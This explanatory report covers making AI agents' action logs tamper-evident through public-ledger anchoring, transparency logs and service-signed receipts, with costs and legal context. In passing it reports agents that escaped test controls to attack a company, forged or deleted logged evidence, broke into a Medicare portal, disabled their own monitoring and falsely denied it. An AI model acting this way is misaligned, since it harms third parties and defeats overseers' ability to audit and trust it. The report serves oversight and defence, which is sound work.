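# Recording AI outputs on public ledgers, and what the records tell an operator choosing an agent

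## What a public ledger can record about an AI system

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as calling online services, sending messages, editing files and paying for things. Many agents now work for people who did not build them, on machines those people do not control. This has created a new use for public ledgers, which are append-only records that anyone can read. Developers write short fingerprints of an agent's outputs to blockchains, publish signed records of its actions in open logs, or list it with its ratings in a public registry, so that nobody can quietly change the record later. Whether an unaltered record is also a reason to trust the agent is a separate question, though people often confuse the two.

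A company gets an offer from a bookkeeping agent it has never heard of. The company is the operator, the party deciding whether to hire an agent, deploy it or let it into its systems. Before it opens its accounts, it will want to know who is behind the agent and what software is really running. The host, the party that runs the agent's software and controls the machine, can swap the advertised model for a cheaper one and keep the name. The company will also want to know what the agent has done before, whether the work was any good, and who would pay if the agent sent $40,000 to the wrong supplier.

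Most hosts can offer a log of what an agent has done, but the code that misbehaves also writes the log, as Figuera argues in *Notarized Agents* (2026). A hijacked agent can leave actions out or invent them, and a host with something to hide can rewrite the log before the owner (the person or organisation the agent acts for) reads it. A public ledger addresses the rewriting. Explaining how it does this, and its limits, requires a little standard cryptography.

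### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, or 32 bytes, whether the input is one word or a year of invoices. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an input they cannot guess. So a host can publish a hash today and keep the text private. If the host later releases the text, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash.

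The comparison works on exact bytes, so if two programs store the same record with its fields in a different order, the hashes will not match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore converts every event in an agent's log to one fixed binary format before hashing it. JSON, the more familiar text format, does not fix the order of fields or how decimal numbers are written.

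A hash keeps a text secret only if outsiders cannot guess the text. If the text is just "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The usual fix is to add a long random number, called a salt, to the text before hashing, and to reveal the salt and the text together.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer uses the private key to produce a signature for a piece of data, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the exact data. Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts sign with a method that uses the elliptic curve secp256k1. Several of the newer agent systems use a different method, Ed25519.

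### A Merkle proof for four outputs

Publishing a separate hash for every output is cumbersome when an agent takes thousands of actions. A Merkle tree combines all the hashes into one. If the bookkeeping agent has produced four outputs, A, B, C and D, its host hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, A with B and C with D, and finally hashes the two pair hashes together. Below, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end.

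```
a = H(A)      b = H(B)      c = H(C)      d = H(D)
p = H(a ‖ b)                q = H(c ‖ d)
root = H(p ‖ q)
```

The host publishes only the root. To show an auditor output C months later while keeping the other three private, it hands over C and two hashes, d and p. The auditor computes c from C, then q from c and d, then the root from p and q, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, C was among the outputs when the host published the root. Changing one digit of C would change c, and therefore q and the root. To pass the check with an altered output, the host would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

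Each doubling of the number of outputs adds one hash to the proof. For one output among a million, the auditor needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor learns nothing about the contents of the other outputs, or about any output the host left out of the tree.

### Public chains

The root must be stored where the host cannot edit it. A public chain is a blockchain that anyone can read and, for a fee, write to. Many independent computers hold copies of it and follow a common procedure for agreeing on the next block of entries. Each block contains the hash of the previous block, so changing an old entry would alter every later hash, and everyone with a copy could see the mismatch. Anchoring, which means writing a hash or a Merkle root to such a chain, can be very cheap. *Tamper-Proof AI Agents*, an undated post under the name of an autonomous AI, Aurora, puts the price on one network, Hedera,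 at about $0.0008 a message, with the entry final in three to five seconds.

Only a fingerprint of the outputs goes on the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that the chain guarantees that a commitment exists, but someone has to store the outputs, the proofs and any decryption keys elsewhere, under a separate agreement about who may see them. If the host loses the outputs, whether by accident or on purpose, the operator has nothing to compare with the 32-byte fingerprint.

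### Transparency logs and their witnesses

A transparency log does a similar job, but is run by one named keeper instead of many computers. The keeper stores the entries in a Merkle tree that only grows, and regularly publishes a signed statement of the number of entries and the tree's root.

Figuera traces logs of this kind to Certificate Transparency, which addressed a weakness in web security. A browser accepts a website's certificate if any one of many certificate authorities has signed it, so one careless or hacked authority can certify an impostor, and the real site's owner may never find out. Ben Laurie and colleagues first specified Certificate Transparency in 2013. It puts certificates in public logs, where site owners can look for ones they didn't request.

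A keeper can still cheat by maintaining two trees, showing the auditor one that contains output C and the operator another that contains a doctored C. The tree alone does not prevent this, because each reader's proofs will verify against the root that reader has seen.

Independent witnesses close the gap by signing the log's state. These witnesses watch the log, though in agent records "witness" can also mean a party that signs what it saw an agent do. In the four-output example, suppose a witness signed the log when it held only A and B, with p as its root. The keeper now presents four entries and a new root, and supplies q. The witness checks that H(p ‖ q) gives the new root. If it does, A and B are still in place and the log has only grown, so the witness signs. If the keeper later presents the four-entry tree with the doctored C, the witness refuses to sign because it has already signed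 a different root for a log of that size.

Readers then accept only a state that enough witnesses have signed. If four of five witnesses must sign, two conflicting histories would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. The idea comes from CoSi, a protocol that Ewa Syta and colleagues published in 2016. Its principle, according to Figuera, is that a diverse group of witnesses should validate an authority's statement and log it publicly before any client accepts it. For the logs that hold agents' records, witnesses check only that the log is consistent, not whether its entries are true, and Figuera assumes that an attacker can submit arbitrary bytes.

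The choice between a public chain and a log depends on who might later disagree. Bindschaedler and colleagues think that a log, or a timestamping authority (a firm that signs hashes together with the date), may be cheaper and simpler when two parties have already agreed on an auditor. For internal audit, they consider linked hashes on storage that nobody can overwrite to be enough. A public chain is worth its fee when the parties never agreed whose records to trust, as is often the case when an operator deals with a stranger's agent.

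### Five claims that people read into a ledger entry

Suppose the host of the bookkeeping agent has recorded the hash of the agent's work on a public chain. People who call that work "verified" tend to combine five different claims.

| Claim | Does the anchored hash support it alone? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| These data existed by this date | Yes, once someone produces the data | Nothing more |
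| This key signed them | No | A signature over the data, and the public key |
| This program produced them | No | Evidence that ties the output to the program |
| The list is complete | No | A party that sees every action, or a rule that exposes gaps |
| The content is true or good | No | A check against the world |

Anchoring a record on a ledger shows only that the record existed by the anchoring date. A host can anchor a three-year-old text today, and the chain will show today's date. To establish an earliest date as well, the host can add something unpredictable to the record before hashing it, such as the hash of a recent block. This shows that the record was assembled after that block appeared, though the text inside may be older.

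An on-chain timestamp shows which account posted a hash and when, but not who wrote the hashed text. Aurora, which ranks methods of proof, overstates the "who" when it puts the timestamp on a level that "proves who AND when". An account has to sign the transaction that carries the hash, but anyone with a copy of the text can hash it and post the hash. Two rivals could both anchor the same market analysis, and the first to do so might not be its author.

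A signature over the text itself is better evidence, but it doesn't prove who wrote the text either. If the analysis carries a valid signature from an agent's key, the agent may have written it, but so may an employee of the host who let the software sign it, a different model, or a thief with a copy of the key. The signature is valid in every case, because the check involves only the key and the bytes. Linking the key to a program requires showing that no person could have used the key. This takes sealed hardware, a protected part of a processor that can sign a report of the software it is running. Linking the key to a company takes a certificate or an entry in a registry of agents. Each of these is an attestation, a signed statement that is only as reliable as the signer's knowledge, honesty and key security.

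It also matters whose key signs the record. Figuera describes Agent Receipts, an open specification in which the platform that runs the agent signs the record of each action. The signature commits the platform to its account of events, which is useful if the platform later changes that account, but it is poor evidence that the account was accurate.

Completeness means that nothing relevant is missing, and it is easy to confuse with integrity. A host can record nine good jobs and leave out a bad one. If the entries are numbered and each contains the hash of the one before, a reader can detect that an entry was removed after it was recorded, but not that a job was never recorded at all. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder, and Figuera likewise distinguishes proving that a log contains a given record from ensuring that the owner has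 found them all.

A hash can't show whether a record is true, because a wrong invoice total can be hashed just as easily as a correct one. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system still protects earlier entries after an attacker takes full control of the host, but it can't guarantee that new entries are true. Anchoring entries more often shortens the period in doubt but doesn't eliminate it.

The operator can't answer any of their questions from the date alone, but it helps with the one about the agent's past, because the host can't later change its account to make the agent look better.

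### A forecast that nobody can backdate

A recorded date is most useful for forecasts, though even there it can mean little. In Aurora's example, an agent predicts that the bitcoin price will be above $100,000 in 30 days. The host hashes the forecast and anchors the hash on the ledger that day. After 30 days, the host reveals the text, and anyone can check that it existed before the outcome and was not backdated.

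A forecast that covers ten yes-or-no questions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. A host with no forecasting ability can write out all 1,024, add a salt to each, anchor every hash, wait for the events, and reveal only the set that turned out to be correct, which will pass every check. At Aurora's price, this costs about 82 cents. With a Merkle tree, it costs less than a tenth of a cent, because the host anchors a single root over the 1,024 leaves and later reveals the correct leaf with a proof of ten hashes, so an observer who counts entries on the chain sees only one.

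A Merkle proof of ten hashes suggests a tree of about a thousand outputs. But honest hosts also put many outputs under one root to save fees, so a large tree is only weak evidence that a host is dishonest.

A perfect forecast is weaker evidence of an agent's skill if the host also committed other forecasts. Suppose a forecast answers ten independent yes-or-no questions, a guesser gets each right half the time, and a skilled agent gets each right nine times in ten. The skilled agent answers all ten correctly with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the guesser does so with probability 1/1,024. If the host committed only one forecast, a perfect result is therefore about 357 times as likely from the skilled agent as from the guesser, which is strong evidence of skill. If the host committed every possible set of answers, one set was certain to be perfect whatever the agent's skill, so the ratio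 falls to one and the perfect set is no evidence of skill.

The date on a record doesn't show how many forecasts the host committed, so an operator can't tell from it whether the record is complete. The operator can address this by fixing the questions and the deadline beforehand and allowing only one hash per account. But one party can still open 1,024 accounts that look independent (Sybil identities), commit a different set of answers from each, and show the operator only the account that scored best. To prevent this, the operator also has to choose which account to test before anyone knows the results.

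### What survives if a signature scheme breaks

People may need records of agents' work to settle disputes years later, when the signatures on them may no longer be reliable. If somebody finds a practical way to forge signatures under a given scheme, a genuine old signature looks the same as a new forgery.

This worry became less remote in the first days of December 2026, when three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had told the government of new findings that bear on the security of some of the cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, in separate guidance mainly for classified and military networks, ordered the removal of several methods, some of them common in software signing and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened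 them. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

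Readers therefore have to infer which schemes are in question. The cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, quotes the NSA's list of things to look for. It includes the family to which Ed25519 belongs, all elliptic curves for ordinary signatures except two larger ones, and pairing-based cryptography, but not RSA, an older method that rests on different mathematics. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, draws a less confident conclusion from the same list because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the larger curves and RSA, so the list would omit them with or without a new attack.

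Chrome's plans give some support to Valsorda's view. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that Chrome continues to trust authorities with 2,048-bit RSA keys, which should be weaker. Garrett, who acknowledges not being a cryptographer, adds that if Ed25519 is also weak, secp256k1 probably is too.

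None of this is settled, but agents' records depend on much of what is on the list. Figuera's system signs with Ed25519. Ethereum's accounts use secp256k1, and the computers that agree on its blocks vote with pairing-based signatures.

The passage that Valsorda quotes concerns key exchange, signatures and certificates. Breaking those would not let anyone produce a second text with the same SHA-256 hash. A report that a host anchored in June 2026 would still match its anchor, and the date would stand for as long as people hold honest copies of the ledger's history. But an attacker who could forge the signatures of a transparency log's keeper and witnesses could fabricate a convincing "June 2026" state of the log that never existed. Saved copies of the old roots, or roots that someone anchored on a chain at the time, would expose the fake. A public chain is less exposed, because an attacker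 would have to displace a history that a great many computers already store.

Whether the signature on the report is still good evidence after the break depends on what the host anchored. If the host anchored only the hash of the text, the signature no longer shows who signed the report, since anyone could have forged it by then. If it hashed the text and the signature together, the anchor shows that the signature already existed in June 2026, when forging one was not yet feasible, so the claim that this key signed these data still holds. Figuera applies the same reasoning to the theft of a single key. Figuera's protocol uses the time the log received the record to decide whether a signature predates the theft, and ignores the date inside the record because a thief can write any date there.

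The phrase "out of reach" is the weak point, because somebody made the December discoveries before the public heard of them, and the affected algorithms still have no official names. An operator therefore will not have an exact date before which old signatures can be trusted.

Forged signatures would affect new records most. Anyone who can forge an account's signature can post under the agent's name and spend its money. Hurst points out that, with certificates, adding a new trusted key does not protect anyone who still trusts the old one. The same is true of agents' keys, so an agent's host would have to retire the old key everywhere, and every operator that checks signatures would have to stop accepting it.

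NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its post-quantum standards, which include a replacement signature scheme, and urges organisations to move to them faster. Public chains may take a while to switch. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks* (2026) mentions research on signatures that rely only on hashes, part of a programme running beyond 2027. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that any one scheme can be replaced quickly. Existing records can be protected more easily. The host, or anyone else with copies, can hash them together with their signatures and anchor the result now, while forging those signatures is still impractical as far as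 anyone outside a few companies and governments can tell.

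## Agent Flight Recorder: anchoring an agent's action log on a public chain

Agent Flight Recorder is a logging program for AI agents. It records each action as the agent takes it and posts a single hash to a public chain about every hundred actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues released it in September 2026 for disputes between organisations that have no reason to believe each other's logs. In one of their examples, a coding agent deletes a live database, and somebody has to establish which command ran, which safety rule checked it and whether a person had approved it. The prototype consists of about 1,500 lines of Python and a 30-line contract (a program stored on the chain).

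### The eight fields of an event

Suppose the bookkeeping agent pays a supplier $40,000. The recorder sits between the agent and its tools, so the payment request passes through it on the way out. It writes one event with eight fields:

1. Intent: the action the model proposed, here a call to the payment tool with an amount and an account number.
2. Policy evaluation: the automatic rules that checked the proposal, their verdicts and the version in force.
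3. Human approval: who authorised the payment, what that person saw, and when.
4. Execution: the exact command that went to the payment tool.
5. Effects: what came back, such as the bank's confirmation or an error.
6. Context provenance: the documents the agent had read, with their hashes, and whether it was working in a test or a live environment.
7. Code provenance: hashes of the agent's software and its tools.
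8. Delegation provenance: which other agent, if any, asked for the payment, and with what authority.

The log records intent and execution in separate fields, so an investigator can see whether the tool sent the sum that the model proposed. The model's reasoning is deliberately left out because it varies between providers and versions, it can raise privacy problems, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. The log can therefore show that the agent read a forged invoice before it paid, but not how it interpreted the invoice.

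If the approval field holds only a name, anyone who controls the host's machine can enter the finance director's name without approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend requiring the approver's signature on the specific action.

### From a hundred events to 32 bytes

The recorder puts the full content of each event, called the payload, in separate storage, where it can encrypt it. It then adds a short record to the log with a sequence number, the time, the name of the tool, the hash of the payload and the hash of the previous record. The previous record's hash links the records into a hash chain.

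After every hundred records (the number is adjustable), the recorder builds a Merkle tree over them. If M_t is the Merkle root of batch number t, the recorder then computes what the designers call the epoch root:

```
R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})
```

The first batch has no predecessor, so 32 zero bytes are used in place of a previous epoch root. Each epoch root depends on every record since the log began. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next epoch root no longer matches one computed from the root before the gap.

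The host's account posts R_t and a hash of the previous epoch root to the contract. The contract stores both with the account's address, the batch number and the block's timestamp.

To check the $40,000 payment, an auditor needs its record, seven hashes from the Merkle tree and the previous epoch root. The auditor uses these to compute M_t and then R_t, and compares R_t with the value on the chain. If they match, the record is the one the host committed to, though the auditor still can't read the payload.

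To let an auditor check one payment, the host hands over the key for that event. The recorder uses a one-way function to derive a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. The auditor decrypts the payment's payload with the event's key and checks that its hash matches the value in the record. The other 99 events stay private as long as the host chooses what to disclose, but if a court makes it surrender the batch key, the whole batch can be decrypted.

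### Why only the anchor exposed a forked log

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five versions of the recorder, each adding one layer to the last: a plain text log, structured events, the hash chain, Merkle batches and anchoring. They generated a synthetic log of 10,000 actions and tampered with it at ten positions. The two versions without linked hashes detected nothing. The hash chain exposed every reordering, as well as edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It missed edits to the last entry and its deletion because no later entry contained its hash. Adding Merkle batches exposed those too, and no version raised a false alarm.

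These figures make the hash chain look stronger than it is. The chain revealed the edits because the later hashes no longer matched, but SHA-256 involves no secret, so an intruder who controls the machine can change record 57 and then recompute record 58, every record after it and every Merkle root. The result is a fork, a second history that matches the real one through record 56. Both histories are internally consistent, so a reader who checks only one will find nothing wrong.

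In the tests, the recorder with anchoring detected all ten forks, because the forked batches gave epoch roots that differed from those already on the chain. The versions without anchoring detected none. The linked hashes and the Merkle tree allow a long log to be checked against just 32 bytes, but those bytes have to be stored where the intruder can't reach them.

They also have to be somewhere the reader will look. A host could keep an honest log under one account and a flattering one under another, anchor both, and tell each customer about whichever account suits it. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't solve this problem with cryptography. The host has to publish its contract and account by some other route, such as a signed statement. If that account posts two roots for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour.

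### Time, storage and a test on 38 real events

On one Apple computer, over 30 runs of 10,000 synthetic actions, the full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes per event. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe this as what the system adds, which is correct relative to keeping no log at all. The plain text log in the same test took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so for a host that already keeps a log, the increase would be only about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Roughly one event in a hundred takes far longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder has to close the batch and sign a transaction. In production, it could submit the transaction in the background.

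Agent Flight Recorder offers only limited evidence from real agents. It replayed 38 events from five runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, on real programming tasks. The overhead was about 14 microseconds over plain logging, less than in the synthetic test. The events were all shell commands, file edits and file reads, so the test did not cover approvals or delegation, the two things organisations are most likely to argue about.

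A separate test measured how easily an investigator could find information in the log. The researchers planted a malicious instruction in a document that a simulated agent read, then asked which safety rule had evaluated the agent's destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a lookup in the structured events returned only the correct one. This improvement comes from the eight fields and would be just as large without a blockchain. The researchers also wrote the questions themselves and compared their system with plain logging, not with a mature audit product.

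### What anchoring costs

Ethereum and similar chains measure the work in a transaction in units called gas. Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to the test network of Base, a second-layer chain, which processes transactions itself and settles them in bulk on Ethereum. Each anchor used 91,800 gas on average. Test-network currency has no monetary value, so the dollar figures are projections. They assume a price of $2,500 for one ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) and a price per unit of gas of 30 gwei on Ethereum and 0.01 gwei on the second layer. A gwei is a billionth of an ether.

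In batches of 100, a log of 100,000 events needs 1,000 anchors, or 91.8 million gas:

```
Ethereum:      91,800,000 × 30 gwei    = 2.754 ETH     = $6,885
second layer:  91,800,000 × 0.01 gwei  = 0.000918 ETH  ≈ $2.30
```

The second layer's estimated cost is 3,000 times lower only because its assumed fee is 3,000 times lower. If the assumed fee on Ethereum had been 1 gwei, the first figure would have been $229.50.

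Larger batches need fewer anchors but leave events exposed for longer. Until the host posts the next root, an intruder can rewrite everything since the last one without contradicting the chain. For 100,000 events, at one event a second:

| Events per anchor | Longest exposure | Anchors | Second layer | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $2.30 | $6,885 |
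| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | 100 | $0.23 | $688.50 |

Few agents act once a second all day. A bookkeeping agent that takes ten actions an hour would need ten hours to fill a batch of 100, and an intruder could rewrite a whole working day of log entries before they were anchored. Anchoring at fixed intervals makes more sense for such an agent. Hourly anchoring takes 8,760 anchors a year, which would cost about $20 on the second layer and about $60,000 on Ethereum at the same assumed fees.

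A host can also anchor riskier events sooner. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes anchoring routine messages in periodic batches and the most important events, such as human approvals and data transfers, immediately. Anchoring the $40,000 payment separately would cost less than a quarter of a cent on the second layer.

Many of the cheap chains rely on a single party to order transactions. If that party stops working or refuses a transaction, the host can submit the anchor through Ethereum instead, with some delay. Roots already on the chain aren't affected.

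### Is a blockchain necessary?

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five ways of fixing a log's contents. A signed digest is a hash of the log that the host signs and gives to someone. The table simplifies their assessment.

| Method | Whom or what the reader relies on | What the parties must agree on first | Cost per event | Does the proof survive if the host disappears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
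| No anchor | The host | Not applicable | None | No |
| Signed digest | The signing key | Whose key counts | Negligible | If someone received it |
| Transparency log | The log's keeper | Which log | Low | If others hold copies |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority | Low | If others hold copies |
| Public chain | The chain's continued operation | Nothing | Medium | The hash does |

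Agent Flight Recorder argues that a chain is worth its fee only when the parties have no agreed record keeper. The paper bases this view on design reasoning and doesn't build or test any of the alternatives.

A host and a client who already know each other can manage without a chain. Every hour, the host signs its latest epoch root and emails it to the client. If the host later produces a different history, the client can show that it doesn't match the signed root, and the host cannot deny the mismatch. This requires no third party and no fee.

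The argument is weaker on timestamping. Anyone who has an authority's public key can check its timestamps, even if the parties never agreed to use that authority. A reader might suspect collusion, but the host can get timestamps from three unrelated firms. This doesn't prevent a fork, in which the host has two conflicting histories stamped and shows each to a different customer. The emails have the same flaw when there are several clients. On a public chain, everyone who looks up the host's account sees the same list of roots. A transparency log with independent witnesses has this advantage too, so it seems to matter more that the list is public than that its keeper is neutral.

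Users of a chain still have to agree on which account, contract and chain are the agent's, or the trick with two accounts works on them.

A chain is still worth paying for when a stranger needs to check the record after the events and there is no witnessed log they would accept. An operator looking into an unknown agent's past is in this position. Brömme, who also builds on a blockchain, accepts that timestamps, transparency logs or a ledger with restricted membership could replace it if users state openly whom they rely on. But an append-only log inside the host's own organisation still requires the reader to trust the host.

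### What the recorder misses

Numbered and linked records don't reveal an action that bypassed the recorder, such as a direct call to the bank by an agent that can run arbitrary commands. The chain of epoch roots doesn't either, because it exposes only missing batches. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a version that runs the recorder's gateway in sealed hardware, so that outsiders could check that the host hadn't modified the gateway. Another approach is for the services an agent calls to sign their own receipts.

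Anchoring doesn't make an entry true either. Brömme points out that a compromised logger could suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute. The intruder could be an AI agent. Brömme cites an independent investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped the controls on a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators found attempts by the agents to forge, edit or delete evidence in transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. Frequent anchoring would have protected whatever the logs had captured before the tampering, but a faked call would still have been logged as a real one.

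A host can also lose the payload. The record would still show that the agent used the payment tool at 14:05, but not whom it paid. A client could guard against this by keeping its own copies of the encrypted payloads. The host could still withhold the key, but it could no longer claim that the payload was lost by accident.

Finally, the host decides when to anchor, so a dishonest host can delay anchoring a root while it alters the records in the batch. If the host has promised hourly anchors, someone watching the chain would notice a three-hour gap, but a chain outage would leave the same gap.

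### Eighty-three days in the Medicare case

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from another agency.

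OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

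The email to the victim came 83 days after the breach. If OpenAI had anchored its agents' logs every hour during that time, the chain would have gained about 2,000 epoch roots. Each root is 32 random-looking bytes, so the one covering the break-in would have looked like the others, and posting it would not have alerted anyone. The evidence did survive, but no one at OpenAI noticed it until the review found it almost two months later, and at least another 29 days passed before anyone told the victim.

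Afterwards, OpenAI offered Services Australia supporting evidence and wrote that it had found no sign that the model had reached patients' records. An anchor made in June would have let the agency check that the log it was shown in September had not changed since. It would not have shown whether the log was complete or whether OpenAI had read it correctly.

Prompt disclosure requires someone to review the logs and a duty to report what they find. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI began rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes another delay. In October the company disclosed two more incidents that it rated critical and had not discovered or disclosed for months. Under the EU's AI Act, Brömme notes, the provider of a high-risk system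 will generally have at most 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. Anchoring the log doesn't help anyone notice an incident sooner, so it doesn't make that period start earlier.

### The logging duty in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act will require some AI systems to keep logs, but its logging article doesn't require them to be tamper-evident. Under *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. These include the times of each use and the people who verified the results. The article doesn't mention hashes, signatures or outside copies, so a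 host could comply with it by keeping a log that the host can edit.

The duty isn't in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed Article 12's starting date but not its content. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The duty probably doesn't cover an ordinary bookkeeping agent.

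Logging more inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors may not satisfy Article 12 either. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that these records are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what and who was supposed to be checking. Flight Recorder's approval and delegation fields record some of this missing information, and would do so even if the log were not anchored on a chain.

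### Erasing data from a permanent record

An anchored log may contain personal data, and European law gives people a right to have such data erased. Nobody can practically remove an entry from a public chain, but the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, adopted in July 2026, do not accept technical impossibility as an excuse. Under the guidelines, a hash of personal data is itself personal data, even when salted, and organisations should use a public chain only if public access is necessary for the purpose. A host can argue that public access is necessary if it wants strangers to be able to check its agent, but not if it anchors the log only for its own auditors. The Board recommends other tools where a chain's strong integrity isn't needed.

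Where personal data must leave a trace on a chain, the Board prefers a proof of existence, such as a keyed hash, with everything needed to interpret it kept elsewhere. Once the host destroys the original data and the key or salt, the hash should no longer identify anyone. Flight Recorder comes close to this pattern. The chain holds only a root computed from a hundred records, which would be hard to connect with a person once the records were gone. But if the host is a sole trader and others can identify the posting account as theirs, the account's address and transaction history may themselves be personal data.

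Suppose an employee's name appears in the encrypted payload of one event, stored off the chain, and the host needs to erase it. Deleting that event's key isn't enough, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, because the host can derive the key again from the batch key. By the same reasoning, deleting the batch key isn't enough while the host still has the master secret. The host would have to delete every copy of the encrypted payload, or save separate keys for everything it wants to keep and then destroy both the batch key and the master secret.

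Even then, the log contains the payload's hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't describe adding a salt, so someone could guess a short or predictable payload and check the guess against the hash. Adding a random salt to each payload before hashing, and deleting it with the payload, would fix this. The proofs for the other 99 events would still work because they use only the hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that any of this satisfies European law. In their view, compliance depends on the jurisdiction, how long the host keeps data and what the remaining metadata reveal.

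A host can also abuse erasure by deleting an event to hide a mistake. Only the event's valid hash remains, just as when the host deletes an event at an employee's request. An operator who finds such a hash can ask for the erasure request, or for a record of it that the host anchored at the time.

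## Sello: receipts signed by the services an agent calls

An anchored action log is still the host's own account of what its agent did. Figuera argues that commercial monitoring tools such as Langfuse and LangSmith share this weakness because they collect data from inside the agent's process. The agent's own answers may be unreliable too. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied weakening the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

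Many of an agent's actions involve somebody else. If an agent buys something, the shop also knows what it bought. Sello (Spanish for a seal or stamp), a protocol that Figuera published in draft in May 2026, has the shop write and sign the record. Figuera compares this to Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report a lost tag's location in encrypted messages that only the tag's owner can read.

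### One purchase, from order to receipt

Suppose the bookkeeping agent orders a $900 scanner from an online shop for the company that hired it and is now its owner. The agent carries an authorisation token, a small signed file that it presents to every service it calls. In Sello, the token also contains the owner's public encryption key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the owner can decrypt. The token can list the logs where receipts should go.

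The token's issuer signs all of this because the agent delivers the key to the shop. If the shop accepted any key the agent offered, a hijacked agent could offer someone else's key, and the owner could never read the receipt.

The purchase takes seven steps:

1. The agent sends the shop its order and the token.
2. The shop checks the issuer's signature on the token and takes the owner's key from it.
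3. The shop fills the order or refuses it.
4. The shop writes a receipt containing the type of action, a hash of the order, a hash of its own reply, the outcome (success, error or denied) and the time.
5. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key.
6. It adds a readable header and signs the header and the encrypted receipt together. The header identifies the shop's signing key and the log, and includes a hash of the token.
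7. It sends the result to the log, which returns a Merkle proof that the entry is in the tree.

The owner finds the receipt by hashing its own copy of the token and searching the log for every entry with that hash in the header. It checks that the header names the log that returned the entry, and that the Merkle proof leads to a root that the log's witnesses have signed. It then looks up the shop's public key in a registry, checks the shop's signature and decrypts the receipt.

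The decrypted receipt doesn't include the scanner or the $900 unless the shop chose to add those details. The owner has to get the text of the order from the host or the shop and compare its hash with the one in the receipt. If the host's log shows an order for one scanner but the agent ordered ten, the hashes won't match.

| | Owner | Host | Stranger reading the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the order and reply | If the host or shop supplies it | Yes | No |
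| Contents of the receipt | Yes | No | No |
| Which service signed, and when the log added the entry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which entries share a token | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not whose token it is |

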